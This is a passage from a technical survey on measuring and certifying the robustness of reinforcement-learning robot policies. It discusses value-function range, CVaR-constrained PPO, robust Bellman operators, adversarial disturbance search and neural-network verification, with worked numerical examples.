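Even if we could look up the exact value of any state without any computation, we would still have to find the highest and lowest values. The search is manageable when we want the minimum of a convex function, because moving downhill leads to it. For general functions, Rust cites a result by Yudin and Nemirovsky that the work needed for optimisation grows exponentially with the dimension, even for randomised algorithms. We have no reason to expect a walking robot's value function to be convex. It may have separate low regions for a backward fall, a forward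 fall and a badly placed foot.

Suppose a policy has a value of 100 everywhere except in one small pit, where its value is 0. If the pit is a tenth as wide as the state space in each of 11 dimensions, it fills a fraction 10⁻¹¹ of the volume. The value function is flat outside the pit, so its gradient can't guide a search there. If we sampled a million states at random, the chance that at least one would land in the pit is about one in 100,000.

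In Hopper, the lowest value may be below the 0 assigned to a fallen robot. The reward includes forward speed, so a robot thrown backwards fast enough collects negative rewards before it lands. Similarly, the highest-value state may be one in which the robot is already flying forwards at high speed. The VFR therefore depends on which velocities we count as possible, and it may be infinite if we don't limit them.

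If every reward lies between r_min and r_max, the VFR is at most (r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ), and computing this bound requires no search. In the example of a robot that either stands or lies on the floor forever, the bound is 100, which is the exact VFR. If the robot recovers after ten steps, the bound is still 100, but the VFR is only about 9.6. Computing the VFR is therefore most useful when the policy can recover from its worst states, but showing that it always recovers requires a search.

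### States without data

In practice, one would usually replace V with the value function learned during training. Ying and colleagues fit theirs to returns from the current policy's own runs. A Hopper that has learned to hop always starts almost upright and repeats much the same motion. At a steep tilt or an unusual velocity, the network has to extrapolate, and the training data does not bound its error.

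Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes a basic difference between reinforcement learning and classical dynamic programming. Reinforcement learning updates its estimate only for the state and action it has just encountered, while dynamic programming updates every state in each sweep. Updating one state and action at a time makes large problems feasible, but reinforcement learning methods have no general convergence guarantees once the states no longer fit in a table.

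A method with proven error bounds has to assume that its data cover the relevant states. *A Universal Empirical Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Continuous State MDPs* (Haskell, Jain and colleagues, 2017) provides such bounds for systems with finitely many actions. The algorithm samples states from a chosen distribution, simulates several next states from each and fits a function to the averaged results. The bounds require that the density of the next state never exceed a constant C times the density of the sampling distribution. If the next state is uniform over a box a tenth as wide as the state space in each of 11 dimensions, uniform sampling gives C = 10¹¹. For a deterministic simulator, no finite C exists, because the next state is a single point and has no density.

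One could reset the simulator to unusual states and collect data there. The data only needs to cover the next states that the disturbed or undisturbed dynamics can reach from a state on a disturbed run, because the argument behind the VFR theorem uses no others. However, finding these states requires knowing where the worst allowed disturbance can take the robot.

If the learned value function is too high by the same amount everywhere, the error cancels when we subtract its minimum from its maximum. But missing data tend to cause errors in unusual states, and overestimating the value of the worst ones makes the calculated VFR too small.

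### Why a sample understates the range

Suppose now that we can calculate exact values for a sample of states. The highest value in the sample can't exceed the true maximum, and the lowest can't be below the true minimum. So

highest value in the sample − lowest value in the sample ≤ VFR

A certificate needs an upper bound on the VFR, but sampling gives only a lower bound. A larger sample can bring that bound closer to the VFR, but it doesn't show how much is still missing. Sampling is therefore useful for rejecting a policy. For example, if the operator requires a VFR below 50, the policy fails if the values of two sampled states differ by 60, but a largest sampled difference of 40 is inconclusive because unsampled states could differ by more.

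Even this inequality fails when the values are estimated. Suppose 1,000 states all have a true value of 100 and each estimate has independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5. The highest estimate will typically exceed the lowest by about 32, although the true difference is 0. Noise widens the measured range and missed states narrow it, so the result may be too high or too low.

### Cases where computation works

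A grid is practical if the state has few coordinates. For a pendulum with one angle and one angular velocity, a grid with 100 points per coordinate needs only 10,000 runs. The result can then serve as a certificate if there is a known limit on how fast the value changes between grid points.

Linear systems with quadratic costs are tractable in much higher dimensions. Let the next state be Ax + Bu, where x is the state and u the action, and let each step cost ½xᵀQx + ½uᵀRu. Warrington, Beuchat and Lygeros (2017), in *Generalized Dual Dynamic Programming for Infinite Horizon Problems*, describe this as the most famous of the rare cases with an exact solution. The optimal cost is ½xᵀPx, where the matrix P solves a known equation. For a fixed linear policy u = −Fx, the cost has the same form, and P solves

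P = Q + FᵀRF + γ (A − BF)ᵀ P (A − BF)

provided that the discounted cost is finite. With 11 state coordinates, this is a set of linear equations with 66 unknowns. If we count every state within distance r of the origin, the best state is the origin, with a cost of 0, and the VFR is ½r² times the largest eigenvalue of P. A computer finds both in a fraction of a second.

The solution applies only when the state and action are unconstrained. Warrington and colleagues explain that with constraints, the optimal cost becomes piecewise quadratic, and the number of pieces grows combinatorially with the number of constraints and the length of the trajectory. Real motors have torque limits, which constrain the action. A linear model of a robot is also accurate only near the pose used to derive it, but the lowest-value states may be ones in which the robot is already falling, far from that pose.

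For more general systems, Warrington and colleagues construct lower bounds on the optimal cost that hold over the whole state space, without a grid. They can't bound the number of iterations, so they don't claim to have overcome the exponential growth. Lower bounds also don't address the hard part of bounding the VFR, which is to limit how high the cost of the worst state can be. They only limit how low the cost of the best state can be.

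Computation is also easy when a system splits into parts that don't affect one another. If each part has its own dynamics and policy, and the total reward is the sum of the parts' rewards, the total value is the sum of the parts' values. If the parts' states can also vary independently, the VFR is the sum of the parts' VFRs. Eleven such parts with one coordinate each need 11 grids of 100 points, or 1,100 points in total, while a joint grid needs 10²². Ten robots in separate rooms satisfy these conditions, but the joints of one robot don't, because each joint moves the others.

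### Replacing the worst state with a tail average

Ying and colleagues get from the value of the worst state to the CVaR of the return in two steps. Write CVaR_q(X) for the average of X over its worst fraction q of outcomes, which approaches the minimum as q approaches 0. They first replace the lowest value with CVaR_q(V(s₀)), where s₀ is a random starting state. They then replace V(s₀) with the return of a single run, which they can simply add up. The following inequality connects the two:

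CVaR_q(return) ≤ CVaR_q(V(s₀))

Both sides average the returns of a fraction q of all runs. The right side uses runs that begin in the worst starting states, and some of these runs may still have high returns. The left side uses the runs with the lowest returns, so it cannot exceed the right side. For example, if there is only one starting state and its return is 0 or 100 with equal probability, then with q = 0.5 the right side is 50, which is the state's value, and the left side is 0.

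If training achieves CVaR_q(return) ≥ β, the worst fraction q of starting states has an average value of at least β. This gives no lower bound on the value of the worst state, because an average can be high even if one of its members is very low. Suppose 99 of 100 equally likely starting states always return 100 and the other always returns 0. The worst 10 percent has an average of 90, so the policy meets a constraint of β = 90, but the worst state has a value of 0 and the VFR is at least 100.

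The constraint can't bound the VFR for two further reasons. It applies only to starting states, and Hopper never starts on the floor or at a dangerous tilt. It also places no limit on the best value, which training tries to increase.

The constraint does protect against disturbances that make no run more than 1/q times as likely as before. The most harmful of these would multiply the probability of the worst fraction q of runs by 1/q and eliminate all others. The expected return would then equal CVaR_q(return), so a policy that truly satisfies the constraint would still earn at least β on average. Like the uncertainty set of Bennett and colleagues, this guarantee doesn't cover disturbances that produce previously impossible runs, as a heavier leg does in a deterministic simulator.

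### CPPO

The resulting algorithm, CVaR Proximal Policy Optimization (CPPO), adds this constraint to PPO. It maximises the expected return subject to CVaR_q(return) ≥ β. To make the constraint easier to handle, Ying and colleagues use a standard formula for CVaR:

CVaR_q(D) = max over η of { η − (1/q) E[(η − D)⁺] }

Here D is the return of a run, and (η − D)⁺ is its shortfall below a threshold η, or zero if there is no shortfall. The best η is the return that separates the worst fraction q of runs from the rest.

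In each iteration, CPPO collects a batch of runs and moves η towards this threshold. It raises a penalty weight λ if the tail average is below β and lowers λ if the average is above β. It then updates the policy as in PPO, with an added term that makes runs below η less likely in proportion to their shortfall.

The algorithm also updates β during training, setting it to the average return of the worst K of N runs in the previous batch, where K/N is larger than q. For instance, the worst 10 percent of runs might have to match the previous average of the worst 20 percent. This pushes the policy to keep improving its bad runs. However, because β keeps changing and is estimated from a small batch, a policy that meets it at the end of training has not met a safety level chosen in advance.

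Ying and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the constraint can reduce expected return. If no return exceeds M, the constrained policy's average shortfall from M is at most 1/q times that of the unconstrained optimum. This guarantee is weak for small q. With M = 300, an unconstrained average of 270 and q = 0.1, the bound on the shortfall is 300, so the theorem guarantees only that the average return is at least 0.

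### What the experiments measured

In 2022, Ying and colleagues tested CPPO on five simulated robots in MuJoCo, training ten policies per algorithm and task, each with a different random seed. Without disturbances, the mean returns and standard deviations were as follows.

| Task | PPO | CPPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,372.2 ± 301.4 | 3,514.7 ± 247.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,245.4 ± 947.3 | 3,680.5 ± 1,121.3 |
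| Walker2d | 2,946.3 ± 944.3 | 3,194.0 ± 648.2 |
| Swimmer | 122.0 ± 7.9 | 182.5 ± 46.0 |
| Hopper | 2,726.0 ± 886.0 | 3,144.6 ± 158.4 |

CPPO has the higher mean in every task, but with ten seeds only the difference in Swimmer, at about four standard errors, is clearly larger than chance would explain. The difference is about 1.5 standard errors in Hopper and smaller in the other three tasks. CPPO's standard deviation in Hopper is less than a fifth of PPO's, which is a more striking change than the one in the mean. That would fit an algorithm that penalises bad runs, although the standard deviation here measures variation between trained policies, not between runs of one policy.

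Besides the tests with altered masses, Ying and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the robots' observations and, in an appendix, replaced the noise with a simple gradient-based attack at every step. They report that CPPO kept higher returns than the other algorithms, especially in Swimmer and Hopper. CPPO also had its largest percentage leads in these two tasks before any disturbance, so its higher returns under disturbance may reflect a better starting point. The drop in return would be better evidence of robustness, but the paper shows these results only as curves of total return.

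Neither the main text nor the appendix reports a measured VFR for any policy, so the experiments don't show that CPPO reduces VFR. In Hopper, CPPO may have increased it, since a fallen robot has value 0 under both algorithms and CPPO's policies earn more reward on average while they hop. One could check by resetting the simulator to a few thousand varied states and running each policy from all of them. The spread in returns would give a lower bound on each policy's VFR, so this test could reveal a large VFR but not prove that it is small.

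## How are a policy's best-case and worst-case values estimated?

The VFR compares states, so computing it requires a search over the state space. The disturbance gap V⁺(s) − V⁻(s) concerns a single state, often the robot's starting state, and requires a search over disturbances. An adversary with only two options at each of 1,000 steps can choose among 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences. Dynamic programming avoids trying them all if the adversary's options in one state don't depend on what it does in another.

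### Robust Bellman operators

Let U(s, a) be the set of next-state distributions p that the adversary may choose from after action a in state s. For any function f of the state, the *robust Bellman operators* are

(T⁻f)(s) = Σ π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + γ min Σ p(s′) f(s′) ]

(T⁺f)(s) = Σ π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + γ max Σ p(s′) f(s′) ]

The outer sums run over actions and the inner sums over next states, and the minimum and maximum are over all p in U(s, a). If f is the value from the next step onwards, T⁻f is the value one step earlier under the worst disturbance, and T⁺f is that value under the most helpful one.

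The worst-case value function solves V⁻ = T⁻V⁻, and the best-case one solves V⁺ = T⁺V⁺. Applying T⁻ repeatedly to any starting function converges to V⁻, because each application shrinks the largest error over all states to at most γ times its previous size. If γ = 0.99 and the initial error is 100, the error falls below 1 within 459 applications.

These equations rely on *rectangularity*, which means that the uncertainty set contains every combination of choices from the individual sets U(s, a). The adversary can then pick the worst distribution for each state and action separately. Kumar, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes*, distinguish this (s, a)-rectangular form from a weaker, s-rectangular one, in which the adversary still treats each state separately but its choices for the different actions in a state may share a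 budget. The weaker form is less pessimistic, and T⁻ still works if it minimizes jointly over the distributions for all the actions in a state.

### How rectangularity exaggerates the gap

Rectangularity describes a gusty wind fairly well, because each gust can differ from the last, but it poorly describes an unknown load, which stays the same for the whole run.

Suppose a walking robot alternates between stance and swing phases and earns a reward of 1 per step until it falls permanently. With the expected load it never falls. With a light load it slips and falls in 1 percent of stance steps, and with a heavy load it trips and falls in 1 percent of swing steps. With γ = 0.99 and a start in stance, the robot's value is 100 with the expected load, 66.7 with the light load and 67.0 with the heavy load, so the true disturbance gap is 33.3. A rectangular set contains all combinations of these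 transitions, including a load that is light in every stance step and heavy in every swing step. With that combination, the robot has a 1 percent chance of falling at every step, so its worst-case value is 50.25 and the calculated gap is 49.75.

A rectangular set that contains all the real disturbances can only lower V⁻ and raise V⁺, so its gap is an upper bound on the true gap. The error is therefore on the safe side, but the bound may be so loose that a sufficiently robust policy fails certification.

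Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, call rectangular sets very conservative because they allow the worst case at every step. They instead give the adversary one budget for the whole run. At each step a disturbance multiplies the probability of the next state by some factor, and the product of these factors along a run may not exceed η. Without this budget, an adversary that could double a probability at every step could make a particular ten-step run up to 1,024 times as likely. With the budget, if the adversary can remember the run so far, the worst expected return is exactly the CVaR of the return at level 1/η, as in the guarantee for CPPO's constraint.

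This budget links the states, so the set isn't rectangular, but dynamic programming still works if one adds the remaining budget to the state. The remaining budget is continuous, so Chow and colleagues interpolate between a finite number of budget levels. They tested the method on path planning in a grid with thousands of states. The budget doesn't describe a constant load either, because it limits the total disturbance but doesn't require the disturbance to stay the same.

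### Hardness without rectangularity

There is probably no efficient way to compute a fixed policy's worst-case value over general non-rectangular sets. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) cites a theorem that it is strongly NP-hard to decide whether this value exceeds a given number, even if linear inequalities define the set. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can approximate the value to within ε in time polynomial in the problem's size and log(1/ε).

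The difficulty comes entirely from the adversary's problem. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes the hardness proof, in which the systems have only one action, so the policy has nothing to decide. The adversary sets n numbers between 0 and 1 that control the transitions, subject to several linear constraints that link them. The rewards are arranged so that finding the worst setting amounts to solving an integer program, in which each number must be 0 or 1. The paper studies sets with a single overall constraint, which this proof doesn't cover.

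Some sets that aren't rectangular are easy to handle. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) points out that if the set contains just two transition laws, one can solve a linear system for the policy's value under each and take the lower value. The same method works for the three loads in the walking example. An operator who is unsure only about a robot's mass can simulate twenty different masses, but the simulations don't show what happens at the masses in between.

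Researchers have also looked for sets that are less restrictive than rectangular ones but still tractable, such as the *r-rectangular* set, in which the adversary chooses r factors independently and each factor may affect the transitions in many states. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) evaluates a fixed policy under such a set by turning the evaluation into a decision problem for the adversary with only r states, which it solves by repeated updates. But *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that evaluation is NP-hard for general convex sets of this kind, even when r = 1, and concludes that the earlier claims of tractability need additional assumptions. With these assumptions, one can rewrite the problem as an (s, a)-rectangular one with extra states. Some methods find the exact worst case without rectangularity, but *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) notes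 that they require significant computation.

### The L1 ball and the value range

For some rectangular sets, the minimum in T⁻ has a simple formula. Suppose U(s, a) contains all distributions within L1 distance β of the undisturbed, or *nominal*, one. This set is an *L1 ball*. The adversary does the most harm by taking probability β/2 from the best next state and giving it to the worst, which changes the L1 distance by β/2 at each end. Kumar and colleagues' formula for the worst expected next value is therefore

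nominal expected value − β × (highest value − lowest value)/2

If the reward is also uncertain by up to α, one subtracts α from the reward in the same step.

If three equally likely next states have values 0, 6 and 12, the nominal expected value is 6. With β = 0.2, the adversary moves a probability of 0.1 from the state worth 12 to the state worth 0. This lowers the expected value from 6 to 4.8, which matches the formula's result of 6 − 0.2 × 6 = 4.8.

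The formula also shows when the VFR bound from the earlier theorem is exact. Suppose the ball has the same radius everywhere and allows a move to any state. In terms of the TV distance ε = β/2, the adversary then subtracts γ × ε × (range of V⁻) at every step, wherever the robot is. Because this penalty is the same in all states, it lowers the whole value function by a constant and leaves its range unchanged. The range of V⁻ therefore equals the VFR, and summing the discounted penalties gives

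V⁻(s) = V(s) − γ/(1 − γ) × ε × VFR

V⁺(s) = V(s) + γ/(1 − γ) × ε × VFR

The disturbance gap is 2γ/(1 − γ) × ε × VFR in every state. Ying and colleagues' constant is exactly right for this full gap, though it is twice as large as necessary for the loss alone.

For example, suppose a standing robot stays up with probability 0.9 per step and a fallen one gets up with probability 0.1. The reward is 1 for standing and 0 for being down, and γ = 0.99. The standing state has a value of 52.4, and the VFR is 4.81. With ε = 0.01, the worst-case value is 47.6, the best-case value is 57.2, and the gap is 9.5. Solving the Bellman equations with the shifted probabilities gives the same numbers.

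The formula is exact only if the ball stays inside the *probability simplex*, the set of valid distributions. This means the best next state must have a probability of at least β/2. With three equally likely states and β = 1, the adversary needs to move 0.5 of probability but can take only 1/3 from the best state. It has to take the remaining 1/6 from the middle state, so the true worst value is 1, while the formula gives 0. With β = 1.2, the formula gives −1.2, which is lower than the value of any next state.

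Kumar, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes*, accept the enlarged set because the formula takes so little computation, though they acknowledge that the set may include "absurd models" and lead to unnecessarily cautious policies. One policy update takes about as long as it would without any disturbance, and the time grows as the square of the number of states. For a general convex (s, a)-rectangular set, it grows as the fourth power. With 1,000 states, an update for the general set would therefore take about a million times as long, ignoring constants.

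Clavier, Le Pennec and Geist (2023), in *Towards Minimax Optimality of Model-based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, keep the set inside the simplex, so it contains only valid distributions. The minimum then has no closed formula, but it can be found by searching over a single number. For the L1 ball, this means capping the next values at some level c before applying the formula, and choosing the c that gives the highest result. With β = 1, the best cap is 6. The values become 0, 6 and 6, their mean is 4 and half their range is 3, so the result is 4 − 3 = 1, which is the correct minimum. Restricting the set in this way also guarantees that repeated updates converge.

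A deterministic simulator satisfies the simplex condition in every state only if the robot always moves straight to the best state. If the nominal next state has probability 1, an L1 ball lets the adversary send the robot to any other state with probability β/2. For example, a hopping robot could suddenly be lying on the floor. This is a valid worst case for the stated set, but it poorly represents the effect of a disturbance such as a slightly heavier leg.

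### A limit on probability ratios

Bennett and colleagues let the disturbance multiply or divide the probability of each next state by at most Λ. This prevents such jumps because an impossible transition stays impossible. Their uncertainty set also leads to a formula that doesn't require the highest or lowest value across all states.

Every next state must keep at least 1/Λ of its probability. After giving each state this minimum, the adversary has 1 − 1/Λ left to distribute, and it fills up the worst states first. Each one can rise from 1/Λ to Λ times its original probability, so the remainder is just enough to fill the worst fraction τ = 1/(1 + Λ) of outcomes. The worst expected next value is therefore

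(1/Λ) × mean + (1 − 1/Λ) × CVaR_τ

where both the mean and the CVaR refer to the next-state values under the undisturbed dynamics. For the best case, one takes the average of the best fraction τ instead.

With Λ = 2 and three equally likely next values of 0, 6 and 12, the mean is 6 and τ is one third. The worst third averages 0 and the best third averages 12, so the worst expected value is ½ × 6 + ½ × 0 = 3 and the best is ½ × 6 + ½ × 12 = 9. The worst disturbance doubles the probability of 0 to two thirds and halves the others to one sixth each, which again gives an expected value of 6/6 + 12/6 = 3.

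The formula depends only on the undisturbed distribution, so one can estimate the worst case from data collected without disturbances. But Λ is hard to choose. If wind shifts the mean of a Gaussian next state, the ratio of the new density to the old one grows without limit in the tail, so no finite Λ bounds it, even when the wind is light.

### Fitted evaluation

Bennett and colleagues estimate V⁻ from recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The policy that produced the data may differ from the one they evaluate. They work with the function Q⁻(s, a), the worst-case value when the robot takes action a in state s and then follows the policy.

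The algorithm starts from a value estimate v of zero. In each round it uses one half of a fresh batch of data to estimate a threshold b(s, a), below which the worst fraction τ of next-state values lie. It then computes a target for each transition in the other half,

y = r + γ [ v(s′)/Λ + (1 − 1/Λ) ( b + min(v(s′) − b, 0)/τ ) ]

and fits a function Q̂ to these targets by least squares. Averaging Q̂ over the policy's actions gives the new v. On average, the term with b equals the CVaR if b is correct.

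An error in the threshold b can only make the result more pessimistic, because the correct threshold maximises the expression for the tail average. In the example with values 0, 6 and 12, any b between 0 and 6 gives the correct tail average of 0. If b is 8, the shortfalls are 8, 2 and 0, so the calculated tail average is 8 − 10 = −2 and the worst expected value becomes 2 instead of 3. When the next values are spread continuously, the expression is also flat near its maximum, so a small error in b lowers it only in proportion to the error squared.

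Errors in Q̂ are more serious because they pass directly into the estimate of V⁻. The convergence proof assumes that the data cover the states the robot would visit under the worst disturbance, and that applying T⁻ to any function the fit can produce gives another such function. Without this second condition, called *completeness*, the rounds may diverge or converge to a wrong answer. Even when both conditions hold, the estimate may converge slowly if the class of functions is flexible, with an error that shrinks only as n^(−1/4) for n transitions.

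### Why the estimator tolerates slow learning

To reduce this error, Bennett and colleagues add a correction. They estimate a weight w(s, a), which measures how much more often the robot would visit each state and action under the worst disturbance than the data do. For a starting state s₀, their estimator is

(1 − γ) V⁻(s₀) ≈ (1 − γ) v(s₀) + average of w(s, a) × [ y − Q̂(s, a) ]

The average is over transitions that were not used to fit w, Q̂ or b. The factor 1 − γ keeps values between 0 and 1 when rewards lie in that range. At each state and action, the average of the bracketed term is the Bellman residual, the amount by which Q̂ fails to satisfy the worst-case Bellman equation.

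If Q̂ and b are exact, the residuals average to zero and errors in w don't matter. If w is exact, the weighted residuals cancel most of the error in Q̂. Some of it remains because the worst disturbance itself depends on Q̂. The theorem bounds the final error by a constant times

1/√n + (error of w) × (error of Q̂) + (error of Q̂)² + (error of b)²

With 10,000 transitions and an error of 0.1 in each part, each of the last three terms is 0.01, about the same as the sampling error 1/√n, while the direct estimate could be off by 0.1.

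The squared terms use the largest error over all states and actions, not an average. This is demanding for a legged robot because a network trained on upright hopping may give badly wrong estimates when the robot tilts unusually. The theorem also requires the weights to be bounded, so the data can't omit states that the disturbed robot would visit often.

If the errors shrink fast enough, the estimate is approximately normally distributed for large n, and subtracting 1.64 standard errors gives a 95 percent lower bound on V⁻. That probability is correct only in the limit of infinite data, and the theorem doesn't give a sample size at which it becomes accurate. If Q̂ is exact, errors in w and b can make the estimate too low on average, but not too high. This guarantee doesn't hold for arbitrary errors in Q̂.

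### The simulations

Bennett and colleagues tested the method on a system with one state coordinate between 0 and 5. The reward is highest at 0, one action lets the state drift upwards, and the other pushes it back for a small penalty. Upward disturbances are always harmful here, so they could work out the worst transition law by hand and compare the estimates with the true V⁻. For each of ten repetitions, they generated 20,000 transitions, half for fitting and half for the final estimate. The mean squared errors, for values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, were as follows.

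| Λ | Fitted Q̂ only | Weights w only | Combined estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000240 | 0.002722 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.004053 | 0.003584 | 0.003244 |
| 4 | 0.009799 | 0.013862 | 0.008721 |
| 8 | 0.006247 | 0.052643 | 0.005713 |

The combined estimator has the lowest error in every row. Without a disturbance (Λ = 1), its error is about one-fiftieth that of the fitted function alone. For Λ of 2 or more, the improvement is only 9 to 20 percent, which is smaller than the spread between repetitions. At Λ = 4, a mean squared error of 0.0087 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, even in this one-dimensional system.

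In each repetition, they fitted the functions five times and kept the 80th percentile of the estimates, because poorly fitted functions make the estimate too low. This improves accuracy, but picking a high estimate weakens the protection against overestimating V⁻. The simulation also left out the best case V⁺, so it didn't measure the disturbance gap.

A second test used a simulator of sepsis treatment with 46 state coordinates and 24 actions. Without a disturbance, the policy's true value was 0.532. The median estimate was also 0.532 for the combined estimator and 0.546 for the fitted function alone. The combined estimate fell to 0.515 with Λ = 2 and to 0.338 with Λ = 4. Nobody knows the true worst-case values for this simulator, so those two estimates can't be checked. The estimator that uses only the weights rose from 0.386 at Λ = 1 to 0.534 at Λ = 2. At least one of these weights-only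 estimates must be wrong, because a true worst-case value can't rise when the adversary gets more options.

### Adversarial search

A more direct approach is to train a second policy, the adversary, to choose the disturbances. The original policy stays fixed, so it is part of the adversary's environment. The adversary observes the state, picks a push, a change in friction or a false sensor reading within the allowed limits, and receives the robot's reward with the sign reversed. This is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, so standard algorithms such as PPO apply to it, including in high-dimensional continuous control.

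If the adversary were optimal, the robot's average return would equal V⁻(s). A trained adversary may be far from optimal, but each disturbance it chooses is one that the set allows, so the damage it causes is real. One can also train a helper that chooses disturbances to increase the return. From the same starting state,

return with the helper − return with the adversary ≤ V⁺(s) − V⁻(s)

Adversarial search therefore gives only a lower bound on the gap. As with a sample of states for the VFR, this can be enough to reject a policy but not to approve one.

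Training might miss the worst disturbance. Suppose no single push topples a robot, but five pushes in rhythm do. Random pushes barely change the return until the adversary happens to find the rhythm, so it has little to learn from. If it never finds the rhythm, the policy will look robust even though it isn't.

As with the VFR, noise in the measured returns can make the gap look too large. A tester who tries many adversaries should therefore use one set of runs to choose the most harmful one and a new set to measure its effect.

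An adversary that corrupts the sensors can also choose a different false reading in each state, so the problem is s-rectangular and its exact solution satisfies a Bellman equation. A constant sensor bias would break this structure, as a constant load does. The average rewards of Liu and colleagues' simulated drone under their two attacks differ by 19.4. If these averages are accurate, the gap between the best-case and worst-case average rewards is at least 19.4, which is 5.6 percent of the undisturbed reward.

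If the equations of motion are known, one can calculate a harmful disturbance without training a second policy. Lutter, Mannor and colleagues, in *Robust Value Iteration for Continuous Control Tasks*, do this for continuous-time systems whose motion depends linearly on the action. Over a very short time, a small change in the state alters the value in proportion to the gradient ∇V, so the most harmful disturbance of size α points directly against the gradient:

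ξ = −α ∇V / ‖∇V‖

If the gradient is (−3, −4) and α = 0.1, the disturbance is (0.06, 0.08), and it lowers the value at a rate of 0.5 per unit of time. For disturbances of the action or of a physical parameter such as mass, similar formulas account for how each one affects the motion. Lutter and colleagues train with these disturbances and report that, on a real pendulum and a real cart-pole with added weights, the resulting policies were more robust than those of standard deep reinforcement learning.

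For an existing policy, the same formula provides an adversary that takes little compute, but the adversary is only as good as the learned value function. At Hopper's tilt limit, the value drops suddenly, and the gradient on the upright side may not reflect the drop. The resulting disturbance is still allowed, so any loss of return measured in the simulator remains valid evidence.

Adversarial search can also handle constraints that make exact evaluation hard. An unknown but constant load can be tested by letting the adversary choose the load once, at the start of the run. In the walking example, the search would find the light load and a gap of 33.3, while the rectangular calculation gives 49.75. The search finds the exact gap here, but in a larger problem the true gap could lie anywhere between the two estimates.

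## Which methods prove a lower bound on the worst-case return?

A proof can give a lower bound on V⁻(s) without finding the worst disturbance, whereas adversarial search can't rule out a disturbance worse than the ones it finds.

### The comparison principle

Suppose someone proposes a function f, perhaps a neural network, as a lower bound on the worst-case value. We can test it with the worst-case Bellman operator T⁻. If f is bounded and

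f(s) ≤ (T⁻f)(s) at every state s

then f(s) ≤ V⁻(s) at every state. The proof relies on the fact that higher next-state values can never lower the result of T⁻. Applying T⁻ to both sides therefore preserves the inequality, and repeating this gives

f ≤ T⁻f ≤ T⁻T⁻f ≤ T⁻T⁻T⁻f ≤ …

Repeated updates converge to V⁻ from any bounded starting function, so f ≤ V⁻. With the inequalities reversed, the same argument shows that a bounded function h with h ≥ T⁺h lies above the best-case value V⁺. The two functions together bound the disturbance gap:

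V⁺(s) − V⁻(s) ≤ h(s) − f(s)

The robot earns 1 per step while it stands, and a disturbance can knock it over permanently with a probability of up to 0.01 per step. With γ = 0.99, the worst-case value of standing is 50.25. If we propose f = 50 for standing and 0 for lying down, T⁻f for standing is 1 + 0.99 × 0.99 × 50 = 50.005, so the test succeeds. If we propose 51 for standing, T⁻f is 50.985 and the test fails. For the best case, h = 100 for standing and 0 for lying down passes, so the gap for standing is at most 100 − 50 = 50. The true gap is 49.75.

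A failed test doesn't show that f is too high. If we keep f = 50 for standing but lower the fallen value to −20, f is still below V⁻ in both states. But T⁻f for standing drops to 49.8, so the test fails. To pass, f must be consistent from one state to the next as well as low enough.

The function f must also be bounded. Suppose there are no rewards and a coordinate x grows to x/0.99 at each step. Then f(x) = x satisfies the inequality with equality, although the true value is 0 everywhere. Working inside a limited region can guarantee that f is bounded. If no allowed disturbance can move the system out of that region, the inequality only has to hold there.

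### Checking an inequality at every state

In a continuous state space, proving the inequality requires a calculation that covers a whole region at once.

The simplest such calculation is *interval bound propagation*. It represents a set of inputs as a box, with a centre and a radius for each coordinate. When a network layer multiplies its input by a matrix M, the new centre is M times the old one, and the new radii are |M| times the old ones, where |M| contains the absolute values of M's entries. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, never decreases as its input increases, so applying it to the two ends of each interval gives the ends of the new interval. The final box contains every output the network can produce from the original box, and usually some it cannot produce.

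The extra outputs appear because interval arithmetic doesn't track how quantities depend on each other. For example, the true minimum of F(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.5x + 0.1 for x between −1 and 1 is 0.1. Interval arithmetic adds the lowest value of ReLU(x), 0, to the lowest value of −0.5x, −0.5, even though these occur at different values of x. After adding the constant 0.1, it gives a lower bound of −0.4.

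*Linear bound propagation* tracks the dependence on x. It bounds each nonlinear operation above and below with straight lines, then combines the lines into a linear lower bound for the whole function. On this interval, ReLU(x) lies above any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. With a slope of 0.5, the two terms in x cancel and the lower bound is 0.1, which is exact.

For more complicated functions, straight-line bounds over the whole box are rarely tight enough to prove the inequality. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* that the verifier α,β-CROWN then splits the box and bounds each part separately, which makes the lines fit more closely. It discards the parts where the lower bound is already positive and keeps splitting the others. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.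 The verifier either proves the inequality, finds a counterexample or runs out of time.

The function to verify can combine the policy, the equations of motion and a proposed f. For a deterministic simulator with a disturbance d, one would prove that

r(s, d) + γ f(next state after s and d) − f(s) ≥ 0

for every s and d in a box. The minimum over disturbances has disappeared because d is simply another input. This test doesn't use TV distance, so it avoids the problem that made the VFR theorem useless for a slightly heavier leg.

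However, the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. With Hopper's eleven state coordinates and three disturbance forces, halving every side of one box produces 2¹⁴ = 16,384 smaller boxes. The verifier also needs the dynamics written as a sequence of basic operations that it can bound. A physics engine that resolves contacts through an internal solver doesn't directly provide this.

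### Reward martingales

One-step inequalities can also bound the average return when the sensors are noisy. In *Robustness Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Control Systems using Reward Martingales*, Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2023) assume a trained policy, known deterministic dynamics and sensor noise with a known distribution. They don't discount rewards, and a run ends when the system reaches a terminal set.

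A function h is an *upper reward supermartingale* if it stays between two constants K and K′ on the terminal states and satisfies

reward + E[ h(next state) ] ≤ h(s)

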